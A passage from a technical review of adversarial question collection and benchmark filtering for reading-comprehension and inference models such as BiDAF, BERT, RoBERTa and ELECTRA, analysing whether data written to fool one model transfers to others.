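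However, the most damaging circle pattern was the same for all 36 models, and one polygon pattern was nearly always the worst of its type. Much of this consistency therefore extends beyond families. Models within a family can also differ, as did two versions of BEiTv2 with the same architecture but different training data, which had different worst cases. One pattern fooled the first version on 78% of the pictures it had previously classified correctly, but the second on only 50%.

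In red-teaming, testers search for prompts that make a model behave harmfully. In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that an attack policy learned on one language model still outperformed random combinations of attack instructions on another.

### Tests built from one model's failures

Some benchmark developers remove the questions that a particular model answers correctly. Comparing how much each model's score falls as a result can show whether other models share that model's errors. If they share all of them, every score should fall about equally, but if some errors are specific to the model used for filtering, its own score should fall most.

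Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, used each of 18 models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and ELECTRA, to filter four existing test sets. Two of the sets cover natural language inference and two cover commonsense questions. The filtering method, AFLite, trains many simple classifiers on a model's internal representations of the examples, then removes the examples that most of these classifiers get right.

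Filtering with a stronger model generally lowered all the models' scores. On MNLI, a natural language inference test, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After the researchers filtered it with a large version of DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, no model scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing. Many of the examples that were hard for the strongest model were therefore hard for the others too.

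Filtering still lowered the score of the model used for it more than the scores of the others. Phang and colleagues ranked the models before and after each filtering, and nearly every model fell several places on the test set filtered with its own pretrained version. These falls exaggerate the difference in accuracy, because scores were so close after filtering that a small change could move a model several places. But chance alone would have moved some models up, and none rose. The researchers also trained the models they evaluated separately from the copies they used for filtering, so the penalty reflects errors that recur across training runs. They measured it only for models with the same pretraining, so it is unclear how much of it extends to closely related models.

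They found signs of the same penalty in test sets that people had written to fool a particular model. For example, RoBERTa did poorly on the rounds of *Adversarial NLI* aimed at it. They did not draw a firm conclusion because they had only two target models to examine.

In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) started with 11,990 multiple-choice questions from a Ukrainian examination for judges. Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the four answer options for each question, in eight random orders, and removed the questions for which it picked the right answer at least five times. The remaining 8,128 questions were supposed to be impossible to answer from the options alone.

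On the remaining items, Haiku scored 20% without seeing the question, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, while GPT-5.6 scored 52%. The filter had removed items that most models could guess, but it left some clues that a stronger model could use.

Comparing scores on the removed and remaining items shows how much of the effect was specific to Haiku. Haiku scored 60 percentage points lower on the remaining items, while 11 other models scored 27 to 42 points lower. A twelfth model, Llama 3.1 8B, chose the first option almost every time, so its results are not very informative. Haiku's drop was larger partly because Ovcharov selected the items using Haiku's own answers, including its lucky and unlucky guesses.

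Models that tended to choose the same options as Haiku also tended to lose more. The correlation between agreement and loss was 0.89 across all 12 models, but fell to 0.58 without Llama 3.1 8B. Sharing a developer did not predict agreement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched Haiku's choices less often than nine of the other models did, although its 41-point drop was among the larger ones. The models never saw the questions, so these results reflect how similarly they guess. Their errors on complete questions could overlap to a different degree.

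Filtering out problems that a model solves doesn't necessarily make it score below its competitors. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of difficult science problems from OpenAI. The team discarded or revised problems that the company's internal models solved, and expected this to bias the test against those models. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 still had the highest score on the olympiad-style problems, 77% compared with 76% for Gemini 3 Pro. Without results on the discarded problems, it's impossible to tell whether the filtering reduced a larger lead.

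### Shared errors and the value of training

Phang and colleagues also found a reason to doubt that shared failures always make good training data. In the two natural language inference tests, where five people had separately judged each example, filtering with stronger models left a higher proportion of examples on which people disagreed. Some of these examples may be hard but valid, while any that are ambiguous or mislabelled would be poor training data.

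Goel and colleagues ran one training experiment, in which a small model labeled training examples for a larger one, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The larger model improved more on tasks where its errors had less in common with the small model's. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy between the two models.

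This doesn't mean that low overlap is good for adversarial data, where people supply the labels instead of another model. A model trained on another model's labels can learn only what its teacher gets right, so errors they share go uncorrected. Adversarial data includes corrections for shared errors, although the trained model may not learn from them.

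## Three models and three question sets in reading comprehension

In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo and colleagues ran a crossed experiment with three models to test whether one model learns from another's failures. They collected a separate set of questions aimed at each model, then trained every model on every set.

### The three question sets

The targets were BiDAF and the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa. All three were trained on SQuAD and scored 77.5, 90.3 and 93.6 F1, respectively, on its validation questions. Workers wrote new questions about SQuAD's Wikipedia passages, so the new sets cover the same subject matter. For each target, the researchers kept 10,000 questions for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. The target had failed to answer every one of these questions under the 40% F1 rule.

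Workers earned $2 for a task of up to five questions. Of the 1,386 people who completed the training exercise, 752 qualified, and the researchers later discarded all the work of 99 whose questions failed a manual review. Workers beat BiDAF 59.4% of the time, BERT 47.1% and RoBERTa 44.0%. A task took about nine minutes against BiDAF and eleven or twelve against the other two.

The researchers also sorted 100 questions from each set by the reading skills they require. The passage states the answer almost word for word for 57% of the SQuAD questions, compared with 8% of those written against BiDAF. The adversarial questions rely more on paraphrase, outside knowledge and combining several facts. One is, "Which musician was featured in the film Stormy Monday?" The passage names four cast members, including Sting, but doesn't identify which of them is a musician. Questions requiring outside knowledge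 or multi-step inference became more common as the target model got stronger.

People found these questions harder too. The average F1 between one checker's answer and the writer's was 78.5 on the test questions aimed at BiDAF, 76.9 on those aimed at BERT and 73.7 on those aimed at RoBERTa. These scores are a rough upper limit for the models, and they come only from questions that at least one of three checkers had answered as the writer intended.

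### What retraining alone changes

Before training on any adversarial data, Bartolo and colleagues checked how many of the failures belonged to one particular copy of the target. They trained each target ten more times on the same SQuAD data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples. The copy that workers had played against scored 0 EM on its own validation questions, by construction. Fresh copies averaged 19.7 EM for BERT, 15.7 for RoBERTa and 10.7 for BiDAF. In F1, BERT rose from 4.9 to 30.1 and RoBERTa from 6.1 to 25.8. (The original copies have an F1 above zero because an answer with a little overlap still counted as a failure.)

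The fresh copies did better without having seen any adversarial questions, because some of the original copy's failures were accidents of its training run. The proper baseline for a BERT model trained on adversarial data is therefore a fresh copy trained without it. Comparing that model with the original copy, which scored zero, would credit the data with almost 20 EM points that come from retraining alone.

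Other measurements suggest that chance differences of this size are normal. Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, fine-tuned BERT models that differed only in their random seed. Two copies gave different predictions on about 8% of the examples in a natural language inference test, although overall accuracy varied by only about 0.2 points. If each copy got 15% of the examples wrong, the second could correct up to 27% of the first copy's failures (4 of the 15 percentage points) while making as many new errors elsewhere.

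Changing the random seed affects a model's predictions more on some tasks than on others. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, trained the large version of RoBERTa with five seeds. Pairs of copies agreed on 98% of predictions in a sentiment test but on 68% in COPA, a small test of causal reasoning. Researchers therefore can't use a retraining baseline from one task for another.

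Current language models show something similar even without retraining. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark of expert-level questions, using only questions that several frontier models had failed. The models they then tested still scored above zero, which they attribute to random variation in a model's answers between attempts.

Bartolo and colleagues suggest using several copies of a model as the target, so that the quirks of any one copy matter less. They collected each of their own training sets using a single copy. Some questions in each set therefore reflect that copy's quirks, which weakens any advantage the set might have for its own target model.

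The fresh copies also show how much the three models' failures overlap. The next table gives the share of questions in each test that models trained only on SQuAD fail to answer exactly.

| Trained model | Test aimed at BiDAF | Test aimed at BERT | Test aimed at RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 88% | 91% | 92% |
| BERT | 54% | 76% | 83% |
| RoBERTa | 51% | 69% | 84% |

The questions RoBERTa fails on are almost as hard for BERT as for a fresh copy of RoBERTa. BERT's failures are somewhat more specific to it, though its baseline is uncertain because ten fresh copies failed on 81% of this test in the retraining check, rather than 76%. BiDAF's failures overlap much less with those of the two stronger models, which already answer nearly half of the questions BiDAF fails on exactly right. If a question's value depended only on whether the trained model gets it wrong, BERT and RoBERTa would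 learn far less from questions written against BiDAF than from questions written against each other.

### Training each model on each set

Bartolo and colleagues trained each model on 10,000 questions from a single source. Their standard data was 10,000 SQuAD questions about the same passages, so neither the amount of data nor the choice of passages can explain the differences. The scores below are F1, averaged over ten training runs.

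| Trained model | Training questions | SQuAD test | BiDAF test | BERT test | RoBERTa test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | standard | 54.3 | 15.7 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| BiDAF | against BiDAF | 20.9 | 11.6 | 14.8 | 13.5 |
| BiDAF | against BERT | 19.8 | 14.4 | 14.5 | 15.0 |
| BiDAF | against RoBERTa | 20.2 | 13.5 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| BERT | standard | 82.7 | 49.3 | 27.3 | 23.0 |
| BERT | against BiDAF | 80.6 | 61.1 | 48.8 | 42.5 |
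| BERT | against BERT | 75.7 | 57.5 | 47.9 | 40.0 |
| BERT | against RoBERTa | 71.7 | 52.0 | 45.9 | 41.2 |
| RoBERTa | standard | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 |
| RoBERTa | against BiDAF | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 |
| RoBERTa | against BERT | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 |
| RoBERTa | against RoBERTa | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 |

Adversarial data helps BERT and RoBERTa on adversarial questions. On the RoBERTa test, RoBERTa scores 41.0 after training on its own set (the questions aimed at RoBERTa), compared with 22.1 after training on standard data. But most of this improvement doesn't depend on which model the question writers targeted. RoBERTa scores 39.9 after training on the questions aimed at BiDAF and 38.8 after training on those aimed at BERT, so it gets 94% and 88% of the gain it gets from its own set. On the BERT test, BERT scores slightly higher after training on BiDAF's set (48.8) than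 on its own (47.9).

Training on the questions written against BiDAF helps the stronger models much more than the overlap of errors predicts. This may be partly because these questions are easier to learn from. They require many of the same skills as the other two sets, such as paraphrase and multi-step inference, but a model trained on only 10,000 examples can learn to answer more of them. Bartolo and colleagues suggest another reason, that training on RoBERTa's set alone leads a model to overfit to particular adversarial questions.

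BiDAF learned almost nothing from any of the sets. When trained on the questions written against it, it scored 11.6 on the BiDAF test, compared with 15.7 when trained on standard data, and its score on ordinary SQuAD questions fell from 54.3 to 20.9. Bartolo and colleagues conclude that BiDAF has an inherent limitation. Too little data is probably also part of the problem, since BiDAF has no large-scale pretraining. When the researchers added each adversarial set to all 87,599 SQuAD training questions, BiDAF improved from 21.3 F1 with SQuAD alone to only about 24 or 25 on its own test, and gained 6 to 9 points on the other two tests. It scored best on all three tests when the added questions were those written against RoBERTa.

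### The self-advantage of BERT and RoBERTa

RoBERTa's lead of 2.2 points with its own set over BERT's, on the RoBERTa test, looks like a benefit of tailored data. However, BERT also does 1.2 points better on that test with RoBERTa's set than with its own, so part of the lead comes from the quality of the set or its resemblance to the test. The self-advantage formula removes this part:

½ × [(41.0 − 38.8) + (40.0 − 41.2)] = 0.5

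This quantity can be calculated for every test from the averages Bartolo and colleagues published, though they did not calculate it themselves. The standard errors in brackets combine the published spread across the ten runs in each cell, and show how much the result would typically change if the training were repeated with new seeds.

| Test | Adversarial data alone | With all of SQuAD added |
|---|---|---|
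| BiDAF test | 0.95 (0.56) | 0.70 (0.25) |
| BERT test | 0.85 (0.54) | 0.10 (0.37) |
| RoBERTa test | 0.50 (0.59) | 0.05 (0.33) |
| SQuAD test | 0.50 (0.42) | −0.10 (0.08) |

With adversarial data alone, the self-advantage is between 0.5 and 1 point on all four tests, and every estimate is less than twice its standard error. Together, the four results aren't much stronger evidence than one, because they come from the same trained models. Individual runs vary more than this, so a developer who trained one model on each set could easily see the opposite result by chance. On the BERT and RoBERTa tests, the standard deviation across seeds is between 0.9 and 2.3 points in the cells used in the calculation.

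Once the training data includes SQuAD, the self-advantage on the BERT and RoBERTa tests is almost zero. Only the 0.70 on the BiDAF test stands out from the variation between seeds. It is hard to interpret because those questions targeted neither BERT nor RoBERTa, and one result out of eight may stand out by luck. The standard errors also leave out the variation that would come from using another 1,000 test questions or having another group of workers write the training sets.

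Adding BiDAF to the calculation makes it less reliable. On the BERT test, the three families score on average 0.5 points lower with their own set than with a borrowed one when they train on adversarial data alone, but 0.5 points higher when SQuAD is included. This reversal is probably unrelated to tailoring. BiDAF learns little from any set, so the quality of the data has little effect on its score. For the other two models, BiDAF's set is the best for this test when used alone and the worst when added to SQuAD. The formula assumes that a set's quality affects every model's score equally, which is not true here, so this change in quality shows up as a change in self-advantage.

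### Each model's disadvantage on its own test

Another result looks more like evidence that some weaknesses are specific to one model family. Bartolo and colleagues trained each model on SQuAD and all three adversarial sets together. BERT and RoBERTa then each did worse than the other on the questions that workers had written to fool it. On the RoBERTa test, RoBERTa scored 52.7 and BERT 54.2. On the BERT test, BERT scored 62.2 and RoBERTa 65.1. The researchers suggest that each class of model may have inherent weaknesses.

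This asymmetry in the tests can't show a self-advantage in the training data, because both models trained on the same questions. It does show that some of the target model's errors recur in fresh copies of it, even after a good deal of training on such errors. Phang and colleagues found a similar penalty when they used models to filter existing tests.

The asymmetry was larger before any adversarial training. With SQuAD alone, RoBERTa leads BERT by 7.6 points on the BERT test, and BERT leads RoBERTa by 2.2 on the RoBERTa test, so the average disadvantage on a model's own test is 4.9 points. With one adversarial set added, the disadvantage is about 3.5 points if the set is BERT's or RoBERTa's, and 3.9 if it is BiDAF's. With all three added, it is 2.2. Data aimed at any of the three models seems to reduce the disadvantage, and combining the sets reduces it most.

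BERT's lead on the RoBERTa test is less certain than it looks. The 1.5-point difference is over three times its standard error in the original study. But *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021), a follow-up to *Beat the AI*, retrained RoBERTa on the same combination of data and reports an average of 53.1 F1 over six runs. Elsewhere it reports 54.2 for that combination, the same as BERT's original score. Details of the training procedure can evidently change the score by about as much as the gap between the two models. RoBERTa's lead on the BERT test is larger, and the reruns support it: RoBERTa scored 64.8 and 65.3.

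The follow-up also trained ELECTRA, which none of the workers had tried to fool. After training on SQuAD and all three sets, ELECTRA scored 76.5 on the BiDAF test, 68.1 on the BERT test and 58.0 on the RoBERTa test, higher than either BERT or RoBERTa scored in *Beat the AI*. A model family can therefore do very well when trained on questions written to fool other models. It is unclear how much of this comes from the data, because the comparison uses one training run and doesn't include an ELECTRA model trained on SQuAD alone. In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo and colleagues found that, after training only on SQuAD, ELECTRA was already considerably more robust than RoBERTa on tests that add misleading sentences to the passage.

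### Stronger targets and ordinary questions

The strength of the target model matters here, while whether it matches the trained model makes little difference. When BERT trains on adversarial data alone, its score on ordinary SQuAD questions falls from 82.7 with standard data to 80.6 with BiDAF's set, 75.7 with BERT's and 71.7 with RoBERTa's. RoBERTa's scores fall almost identically, from 82.8 to 72.1.

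Bartolo and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that workers who face a stronger model have to write questions that are less like SQuAD's. The second is that BERT and RoBERTa may be unable to learn fully from questions designed to beat them. The two models' scores fall by similar amounts on each set, which favours the first explanation. Faulty questions, which are probably more common in the training sets aimed at stronger models, may add to the problem.

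Adding the full SQuAD training set restores performance on ordinary questions. With any of the adversarial sets added to SQuAD, BERT scores between 87.1 and 87.2 on these questions, compared with 86.9 with SQuAD alone. RoBERTa scores between 86.5 and 86.7, compared with 86.3. Both models keep their gains on adversarial questions, and most of those scores rise further. SQuAD outnumbers each adversarial set by almost nine to one, but such a large ratio may not be necessary. In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo and colleagues mixed 2,000 newly collected questions with 2,000 from SQuAD. Performance on SQuAD was similar or slightly better when the new questions included some adversarial ones.

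Including SQuAD also changes which adversarial set is best. Used alone, BiDAF's set gives the highest or nearly the highest score on every adversarial test for both BERT and RoBERTa. With SQuAD added, the sets aimed at stronger targets take the lead. The averages of BERT's and RoBERTa's scores make this easier to see:

| Set added to SQuAD | BiDAF test | BERT test | RoBERTa test |
|---|---|---|---|
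| against BiDAF | 68.1 | 54.3 | 43.3 |
| against BERT | 69.1 | 56.6 | 44.7 |
| against RoBERTa | 68.9 | 57.0 | 46.9 |

Replacing BiDAF's set with RoBERTa's adds 3.6 points on the RoBERTa test. Some of that gain could come from the training set resembling the test, but the same replacement also adds 0.8 points on the BiDAF test, where resemblance should favour BiDAF's set. The most likely explanation is that hard questions help a model that also trains on plenty of ordinary ones. A developer choosing between these sets would gain more from questions aimed at a strong model, combined with standard data, than from questions aimed at the model being trained.

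Training on all three sets together does better still. On the RoBERTa test, it raises BERT from 47.8 with the best single set to 54.2, and RoBERTa from 45.9 to 52.7. Combining the sets also triples the amount of adversarial data, so much of the improvement could come from quantity alone rather than the variety of targets. In the follow-up, going from 8,000 to 10,000 adversarial questions added 0.5 points for RoBERTa across the three tests. At that rate, another 20,000 questions would add about 5 points.

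A test aimed at a weak model still becomes outdated quickly. After training on everything, RoBERTa scores 74.1 on the BiDAF test, close to the human score of 78.5. On the RoBERTa test it scores 52.7, which is 21 points below the human score. Phang and colleagues tried a wider range of SQuAD-trained models on the three sets and found that questions aimed at stronger targets were generally harder for all of them. The BiDAF questions may therefore be of little use for measuring a new model but still be good for training it.

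### Questions from other collections

Bartolo and colleagues also tested the models on two collections by other groups, using only the questions that fit SQuAD's format. Many DROP questions involve comparing or counting things in a passage. Natural Questions consists of queries people typed into Google. The researchers used a small part of each collection to choose between versions of a trained model, so the selection already took the new style of question into account.

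Training on any of the adversarial sets gave far better results on DROP than training on standard data. BERT's F1 rose from 28.9 to 50.6 with BiDAF's set and to about 47.5 with either of the others. RoBERTa's rose from 39.4 to 55.4 with BiDAF's set, 52.6 with BERT's and 51.2 with its own. But DROP's question writers had also worked against a BiDAF model, so DROP isn't an independent check on adversarial data. In the researchers' samples, 60% of DROP's questions required a comparison, as did 11% of those in BiDAF's set, 1% in BERT's and 3% in RoBERTa's. BiDAF's set probably transferred best because it contained more comparison questions.

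Natural Questions is a better test of ordinary reading because its questions weren't aimed at any model. Trained on BiDAF's set, BERT scored 69.8, compared with 68.2 with standard data, and RoBERTa scored 66.9, compared with 62.8. Trained on RoBERTa's set, BERT scored 5.8 points lower than with standard data, and RoBERTa scored 1.2 points lower. The pattern resembles the one on SQuAD, except that here the set aimed at BiDAF, the weakest target, is slightly better training data than the standard set.

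*Beat the AI* has no results on these two collections for models trained on a mix of SQuAD and adversarial data. The follow-up partly fills this gap. On another version of Natural Questions, RoBERTa scored 58.5 when trained on SQuAD alone and 68.7 when all 30,000 adversarial questions were added. Its average over six question-answering tests, including SQuAD itself, rose from 60.9 to 64.2. Only one of the two training sets had extra questions, so the comparison doesn't show whether 30,000 new ordinary questions would have helped as much.

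### One task and one ladder of models

The experiment covers one task, in English, on Wikipedia passages. Its three target models differ in both accuracy and design. BiDAF is the least accurate and the least like the others, and RoBERTa differs from BERT in pretraining as well as accuracy. When results change with the target, it's therefore impossible to tell how much is due to its accuracy and how much to its design. Separating the two would require weak and strong versions of at least two model families, with a question set written against each.

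BERT and RoBERTa are also closely related, so transfer between them is an easy test. Transfer from either one to BiDAF would be a harder test, but BiDAF learns too little to show whether data from a distant family suits it less well. This leaves strong evidence for transfer between distant families in only one direction, from BiDAF to the two transformers.

At the other extreme, fresh copies of BERT or RoBERTa start from the same pretrained parameters as the target and differ only in fine-tuning, so they are closer to the target than a separately pretrained member of the family would be. Zhong and colleagues found that two large BERT models differ on 8.6% of predictions if only the fine-tuning seed changes, and on 10.1% if the pretraining seed changes too. A question set aimed at one BERT model might fit a separately pretrained BERT slightly less well, which would shrink an already small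 self-advantage.

These scores are hard to compare with those of current language models, which answer in free text and lose EM and F1 points when a correct answer is worded differently from the reference. Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, had people judge answers from eight language models on four reading-comprehension data sets. EM correlated with those judgements at only 0.22 and F1 at 0.40, compared with 0.85 for the best language model acting as a judge. A language model's low F1 may therefore reflect its wording. With that caveat, adversarial questions in SQuAD's format remained difficult well after BERT. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports substantially lower scores on them than on SQuAD itself, both before and after the models' final stages of training.

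## A randomised comparison of adversarial and ordinary question writing

*Beat the AI* compared adversarial questions with SQuAD questions about the same passages. But different people had written the SQuAD questions about four years earlier, under different rules, so part of the measured gain may come from those differences. In 2021, Kaushik and colleagues removed most of these differences by recruiting all their question writers for a single study and randomly assigning them to conditions.

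### Three groups of writers

The study had 741 question writers, all from Mechanical Turk. One group tried to fool BERT-large, another tried to fool ELECTRA-large, and the third wrote questions without a model. All three groups saw the same pool of passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, and wrote five questions about each passage.

Both target models were trained on the same roughly 23,100 examples from Natural Questions and were about equally accurate on held-out questions, where BERT scored 73.1 EM and ELECTRA scored 74.2. The targets in *Beat the AI* also differed greatly in accuracy.

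Every writer earned $0.75 for five questions. Those writing against a model earned another $0.15 for each question it got wrong, judged by the same 40% F1 rule as in *Beat the AI*, so five wrong answers doubled their pay. They could also submit questions that the model answered correctly.

Kaushik and colleagues then built three training sets of equal size. For each passage with at least one question that had fooled BERT, they put every such question into the "fooled" set. They put the same number of questions, drawn at random from all five attempts on that passage, into the "random" set, and the same number from the group without a model into the standard set. Each set had about 11,300 training questions. The same procedure for ELECTRA gave three sets of about 14,700.

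The researchers trained BERT, ELECTRA and RoBERTa on every set, ten times each. RoBERTa was never a target, so all the adversarial data it was trained on had been aimed at other models.

### What random assignment removes

Random assignment, with roughly 250 writers in each group, should keep differences in skill and determination between the groups small. If workers could choose their task, a contest against a machine might attract the more skilled or determined ones, whose questions might make better training data even if the contest itself had no effect. The two groups also had the same passages and matched numbers of questions, which rules out differences in subject matter and quantity.

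Writers in the adversarial condition saw a model's answers, had a goal and could earn a bonus, and the study can't show which of these changed their questions. Selecting only the questions that fooled the model also brings back some of the bias that randomisation removed, because writers who were good at fooling the model contribute more questions to the fooled set. The BERT and ELECTRA sets cover somewhat different passages, since each includes only passages on which its own target model failed.

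Each condition also has only one collection of questions, so the ten training runs don't measure how much another group's questions would have differed.

### Gains on adversarial questions

RoBERTa clearly benefited from training on questions that had fooled BERT. It scored 6.3 EM points higher on held-out questions of this kind than it did after training on standard data. The gains were similar or larger on the three test sets from *Beat the AI*, which other workers had written to fool other copies of the models: 6.2 points on the BiDAF test, 9.3 on the BERT test and 9.1 on the RoBERTa test. These gains can't come from better writers or easier passages, and the outside tests make it less likely that they come from quirks shared by the study's own training and test questions.

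BERT and ELECTRA did less well with data aimed at themselves. BERT gained only 0.8 points on the questions that had fooled it. ELECTRA did no better on the outside adversarial tests with questions aimed at it than with standard questions. However, it scored about 3 points higher on the RoBERTa test after training on random attempts to fool BERT.

It is tempting to conclude that models learn little from their own blind spots and more from other models' failures. But the comparison between RoBERTa and BERT can't support this. In the notation used earlier, the difference between their gains is

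G(RoBERTa, BERT) − G(BERT, BERT) = L(RoBERTa) − L(BERT) + H(RoBERTa, BERT) − H(BERT, BERT)

The left side is 6.3 − 0.8 = 5.5 points. All of it could come from the first two terms on the right, which measure how well each model learns from adversarial data of any kind. RoBERTa had ten times as much pretraining text as BERT, so it may learn better from any such data. Checking this would require a question set aimed at RoBERTa, which the study doesn't have.

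*Beat the AI* reports how much BERT and RoBERTa gained over standard data by training on adversarial questions aimed at one of them. On the BERT test, training on BERT's set raised BERT's score by 20.6 F1 points and RoBERTa's by 15.8. On the RoBERTa test, training on RoBERTa's set raised RoBERTa's score by 18.9 points and BERT's by 18.2. Both models seem able to learn from their own failures, at least compared with a close relative.

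### The self-advantage of BERT and ELECTRA

ELECTRA's better result with questions aimed at BERT may likewise reflect better data rather than anything particular to ELECTRA. Questions were written to target both BERT and ELECTRA, and each model was trained on the other's data, so the self-advantage formula can separate the two explanations. Kaushik and colleagues did not calculate self-advantage, but their published averages are enough to do so. The table shows the results alongside the earlier ones for BERT and RoBERTa with adversarial data alone.

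| Outside test | BERT and ELECTRA, randomised study (EM) | BERT and RoBERTa, *Beat the AI* (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| BiDAF test | −0.5 | 0.95 |
| BERT test | 0 | 0.85 |
| RoBERTa test | −0.15 | 0.50 |

A self-advantage of −0.15 means that the differences between training on own and borrowed data add up to only −0.3 points across the two models. Any points ELECTRA lost on the RoBERTa test by training on its own set instead of BERT's were nearly matched by the points BERT gained by training on its own set instead of ELECTRA's. So either one set was better for both models, or the choice of set made little difference to either. Nothing suggests that tailoring the data to the trained model helped or did meaningful harm.

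The scores behind these estimates vary a lot across the ten runs, so a true self-advantage of a point in either direction would be hard to detect. The EM and F1 columns are on different scales, though both are close to zero. The sets aimed at ELECTRA were about 30% larger than those aimed at BERT. This difference would matter in a direct comparison, but it cancels in the formula if both models benefit equally from extra data.

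Oddly, the published scores also show that BERT did far worse on the outside adversarial tests after training on the larger standard set than on the smaller one, although the same group had written both. Comparing this low baseline with BERT's score after training on ELECTRA's questions exaggerates the gain. The problem doesn't affect the self-advantage, which doesn't use the standard sets.

The other, more serious oddity is that some rows of ELECTRA's results in the same table are repeated, which could be a copying error. If so, it might affect both the self-advantage and the finding that ELECTRA gained nothing from its own data.

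### Ordinary and unfamiliar questions

Models trained on adversarial data and models trained on standard data did about equally well on held-out questions from Natural Questions, the source of the targets' training data. These were the ordinary questions the models had the best chance of answering, because the study also took its passages from Natural Questions.

Kaushik and colleagues also tested the models on the 12 collections of the 2019 MRQA shared task, a competition that tested question-answering systems on unfamiliar sources. The collections range from trivia and news to film plots, school exams and biomedical papers. BERT did significantly better on 9 of the 12 when trained on standard data than when trained on adversarial data aimed at BERT. The researchers report gaps of more than 10 EM points on six collections, although their table shows seven when standard data is compared with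 the fooled set. On the biomedical questions, BERT scored 23.5 EM with the fooled set and 35.1 with standard data. The other models showed similar trends.

DROP was often an exception, as one might expect, since its questions were written to fool a model. RoBERTa, for example, scored about 7 points higher on DROP after training on a random sample of attempts to fool ELECTRA than after training on standard data.

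The same training can thus make a model more robust to adversarial questions and less accurate on unfamiliar ordinary ones. A mismatch between the data and the trained model probably doesn't explain these losses, since BERT was the intended target. The losses are also too large to dismiss. A developer who looked only at the adversarial tests would choose the adversarial data, even though the standard data gives better results on the biomedical test.

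When Kaushik and colleagues added each new set to the 23,100 original examples, adversarial data matched standard data on more of the 12 collections than before. On adversarial tests, adversarial data generally kept its advantage for BERT and RoBERTa but lost it for ELECTRA, which scored about a point higher with standard data than with data aimed at it. Adversarial questions made up only a third of the mixture for BERT, so the smaller losses may reflect dilution as well as better coverage.

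*Overconfidence in the Face of Ambiguity with Adversarial Data* (Li and Michael, 2022) compared natural language inference models trained on ordinary and on adversarial examples. Accuracy showed no clear difference, but the model trained only on adversarial examples was considerably more overconfident, especially on ambiguous inputs. Training on both kinds of data reduced the effect. One plausible cause is that people filter adversarial examples for agreement on the label, which leaves few ambiguous examples to train on.

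The worse results on unfamiliar tests might also come from stopping data collection early. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) argued in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* that one round of collection is too few, and ran 20.

### Trying to fool a model and succeeding

If the model's failures carried the useful information, the fooled sets should make better training data than the random sets.

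Models trained on the fooled sets usually did worse than models trained on the random sets, both on the outside adversarial tests and on the 12 MRQA collections. RoBERTa did better with the fooled set on held-out questions that had fooled BERT, but these were selected in the same way as the training data. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that trying to fool a model explains their results better than succeeding does.

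If one of the five questions about a passage fooled the model, a random draw has a 20% chance of picking it. If two did, the chance of picking one of them is 40%. At least a fifth of the random set should therefore be questions that fooled the model, so the difference between the two sets understates whatever effect fooling the model has.

Success at fooling the model might hurt partly because faulty questions make up a larger share of the questions the model gets wrong than of all the questions attempted. Workers checked only a sample of the questions in this study, so some faults probably remained.

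The other reason is that the random set keeps more of the questions the target could already answer, which may help a model retain that ability. Whether a question fooled the target had only a weak effect, so most of the benefit may come from how people write when they face a model, and little from the particular errors they expose. If so, the data's usefulness to another model should depend less on which model the writers faced.

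### How the questions changed

Because writers were assigned at random, the differences between the groups' questions show what the contest did to their writing. Kaushik and colleagues counted the first words of the questions in the matched development sets for BERT:

| First word | Standard | Random attempts | Fooled BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | 416 | 492 | 587 |
| Who | 220 | 182 | 159 |
| When | 148 | 103 | 50 |

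The middle column shows how the questions people tried changed, and the last column also includes the effect of keeping only the questions that fooled BERT. "When" questions fell by 30% among all attempts and by 66% among the successful ones. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so these questions seldom fooled it, and writers who noticed this had a reason to stop asking them.

ELECTRA's sets changed in much the same way. Questions about dates fell from 223 in the standard set to 157 among random attempts and 86 among successes, a 61% drop overall. Both models were apparently strong on the same easy questions, so both groups of writers moved away from them. This may partly explain why the self-advantage is so small, because people who write questions against different transformers can end up producing rather similar data.

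The shift in question types may also explain the losses on unfamiliar tests. Many ordinary questions ask for a person or a date, and the fooled set contains fewer of them. The study did not test this directly, for instance by restoring the original mix of question types and retraining.

The pattern is less consistent for numerical questions. In samples of 100, the researchers classed 7 standard questions as numerical, compared with 18 of the random attempts against BERT and 11 of the successful ones. For ELECTRA, they counted 10 among the standard questions, 9 among the random attempts and 8 among the successful ones. A larger share of numerical questions therefore can't easily explain why training on the random attempts against ELECTRA improved RoBERTa's results on DROP, which contains many such questions.

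A few writers looked for loopholes in the instructions, which told them to avoid questions about the passage's form. One asked for the number that was one digit less than the largest number in the text. The checkers removed most questions of this kind, but some reached the final data. Kaushik and colleagues suggest giving writers an existing question to edit, which would leave them less freedom to write whatever fools the model fastest.

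### A second randomised study disagrees

Later in 2021, in *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo and colleagues also assigned writers at random and got a better result for adversarial data. The target was an ELECTRA model already trained on SQuAD, the *Beat the AI* questions and synthetic adversarial questions. They then trained a fresh ELECTRA, without that earlier training, on the new questions, so the data was again self-adversarial. Each condition had 2,000 questions, and three other workers checked each question.

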